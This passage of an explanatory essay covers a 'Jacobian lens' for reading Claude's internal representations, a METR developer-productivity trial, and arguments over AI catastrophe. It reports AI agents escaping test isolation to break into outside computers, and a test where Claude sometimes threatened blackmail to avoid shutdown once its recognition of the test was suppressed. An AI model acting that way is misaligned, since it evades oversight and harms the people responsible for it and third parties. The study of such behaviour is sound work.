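1. Take the list of numbers, *h*, that the model holds for one word of a text at one of its middle layers.
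2. Calculate how a tiny change in *h* would change the numbers in the final layer, both for that word and for later ones.
3. Average these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, so that what remains is the usual effect of *h* and not its effect in one particular sentence.
4. Use the average to turn any new *h* into a ranked list of words that the model is inclined to produce, now or later.

In symbols, the lens for a layer is the average of the derivatives ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer).

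The researchers gave Claude the phrase "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it answered "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked highly in the model's middle layers. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant" and changed nothing else, Claude answered "6".

The researchers repeated this on 50 questions that needed an unstated middle step. Swapping that step produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on two larger models. The swap took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the model identified the animal before it computed the number, and that the "ant" pattern doesn't simply contain a trace of "6".

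Gurnee and colleagues also made the kind of comparison that the autoencoder studies showed was needed. They used a different method to find the model's pattern for each middle step, then split the pattern into a part that could be read with the lens and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the remainder from affecting the readable part.

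This is progress in explaining how a model reaches an answer, but it covers a small part of what the model does. The patterns the lens can read never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, Claude identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, so it evidently also represented the language in some form that the replacement did not affect.

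The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single word or part of a word, and nobody can make sense of some of the lists it produces. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what determines which concepts appear in it. They expect it to help check models for dangerous plans, but they don't claim it would reveal every such plan.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) presents the views of outside experts. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had reproduced the core results on Qwen, a Chinese model. He expected the lens to help suggest hypotheses but to raise many false alarms. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cited an earlier finding that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers has little to do with how it actually added them.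 Asking a chatbot how it works therefore can't replace examining its internal processes.

Researchers got useful results from the Jacobian lens before they knew quite why it worked. Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) wrote in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that it was unclear what allows the lens to detect some patterns. They derived which kinds of pattern it favours, but took no position on whether these form a "global workspace", the name of a theory of human consciousness. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens as an approximation and proposed a version that is better at finding the right middle step.

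Drew McDermott might have objected to the vocabulary in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes the words in the lens as Claude's "internal thoughts". In one experiment, the researchers told Claude not to think of something while it copied out a sentence. The concept nearly always appeared in the lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic suggests that Claude seems to notice its own lapse. But suppression almost never worked, so the researchers had hardly any successes to compare with the failures, and the instruction alone might produce "damn". The researchers acknowledge this in the full paper and call the interpretation speculative. Fewer readers would have imagined that Claude was exasperated if the lens had printed a meaningless label like G0034 instead of a swear word.

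### Programmers who thought they were faster

Experts can also misjudge how AI affects work they do every day. In 2025 the research organisation METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, which Becker, Rush and colleagues described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

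Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by 19%. Economists had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%.

The programmers overestimated the tool even after using it, when they should have known most about it. They had little chance to notice their mistake, because people don't normally do the same task both with and without AI. Waiting for a program to write code may also feel easier than writing it, and people may mistake less effort for less time. The programmers were experts in software but hadn't built the AI models, and a group of 16 can't represent the whole profession.

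The slowdown may have been temporary. In February 2026, METR reported on a follow-up in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many programmers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial missed much of its benefit. The programmers in the 2025 trial still misjudged their own work, but the 19% slowdown measured then is probably not the effect of today's tools.

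Laboratories have made a more serious mistake of this kind with their own test systems. In 2026, more than one leading company found that AI agents it thought were isolated from the internet had reached it and broken into other organisations' computers. This was partly due to ordinary software and network settings, which people had written and could have read.

### Those who warn, reassure or dismiss

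If people easily believe they understand AI, we should suspect the same of those who warn about it. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They conclude that if anyone uses anything like today's methods and understanding to build an AI far more capable than people, everyone will die.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Amodei, start from the fact that developers grow AI systems rather than design them in detail. Training rewards behaviour, so developers can't use it to set a system's goals directly. Evolution favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a very capable AI to end up with goals just as remote from what its makers intended, and to use the world's resources to pursue those goals at people's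 expense.

Critics agreed more with the book's premises than with its conclusion. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can test a model in many situations, examine its insides and adjust it, and evolution could do none of this. He also complained that the book moves too easily from a machine with slightly wrong aims to one with catastrophic aims. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine Asterisk, objected that its argument depends on AI improving in a sudden leap, and that the book does too little to show this will happen.

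Part of the case for catastrophe relies on something like counting. A machine could have a vast number of possible goals, and few of them are good for people, so a developer who can't choose among them will probably get a bad one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) criticised this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Far more settings of a network's weights work only on the training pictures than work on both those and new ones. If counting alone determined the result, networks would never learn to recognise anything new. The network that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels shows that the bad settings exist, but with correct labels, training usually finds a good one.

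This defeats the bare counting argument, but it doesn't show that training will produce the aims developers want. The greengrocer's program, for example, fitted every receipt but priced one apple at either 30 pence or 70 pence, depending on where it started.

Confident reassurances about AI often rest on an equally thin account of how it works. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen described AI as mathematics and code that people build and control, and said it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. People do build and control the training program, but the evidence shows that this does not give them control over what the system learns. A system can also do harm without being alive, as the agents that broke out of their tests did.

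Others dismiss language models as mere word predictors. The best-known version of this view, from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" that strings words together according to how they usually combine, with no reference to meaning. Language models are first trained to predict the next word, but that objective doesn't specify how the network achieves it. To predict "8", Claude used a pattern for "spider", a word that was nowhere in the text. Gurnee and colleagues found such patterns even in a model trained only to predict the next word. These findings show that "it only predicts the next word" leaves out how the model makes its predictions, which is the part that needs explaining. They don't prove that Claude understands spiders as a person does.

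### Predicting an outcome without knowing the mechanism

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that they claim to know too much with an analogy. Nobody can follow the molecules in a glass of hot water, but anyone can predict that an ice cube in it will melt. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point with the example of a weak chess player who correctly expects to lose. If they are right, people can know what the outcome of a future AI will be without knowing how it will work.

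People can often predict what a system will do without understanding how it works, and AI offers examples. The forecasters who predicted benchmark scores for 2025 came close on four out of five by extending a trend, though they could not explain any model's answers. Predictions about ice and chess are reliable for a similar reason, because people have watched a great deal of ice melt and strong players have beaten weak ones in millions of games.

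Aspirin shows the limits of such knowledge. Long before Vane, doctors could predict that it would ease a headache because it had done so for many patients. They also gave it to feverish children for some eighty years before researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. Decades of use had not revealed the risk, and neither had Vane's explanation of how aspirin relieves pain, which came about a decade before researchers found the link. They found it by comparing children who fell ill with children who did not.

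A developer's record with a language model has similar gaps. If a model has answered a million ordinary requests with few errors, she can reasonably expect few errors in the next thousand. She has less reason to trust a good record in safety tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model never resorted to blackmail, but early in the emails, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. The suppression may have disturbed the model in other ways, but the model's good behaviour may also have depended partly on recognising the test, which a record made up entirely of tests couldn't have revealed.

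There is no record of how machines far more capable than people behave, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't base their confidence on the example of ice cubes. They have to base it on their premises about goals, power and the chance to correct mistakes, all of which are disputed. The lack of a record also weakens the opposite prediction, that such machines will be safe because most of today's are. The engineers Colin Allen describes, who improve their designs by repeated testing, could build such a record only if early failures were small enough to learn from.

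The two sides still don't need to be equally certain to justify what they recommend. A driver who doesn't know whether a bridge will hold has good reason to stay off it, even without proof that it will fall. Ignorance can support Yudkowsky and Soares's call to stop building such machines without supporting their near-certainty about what would happen if someone built one.
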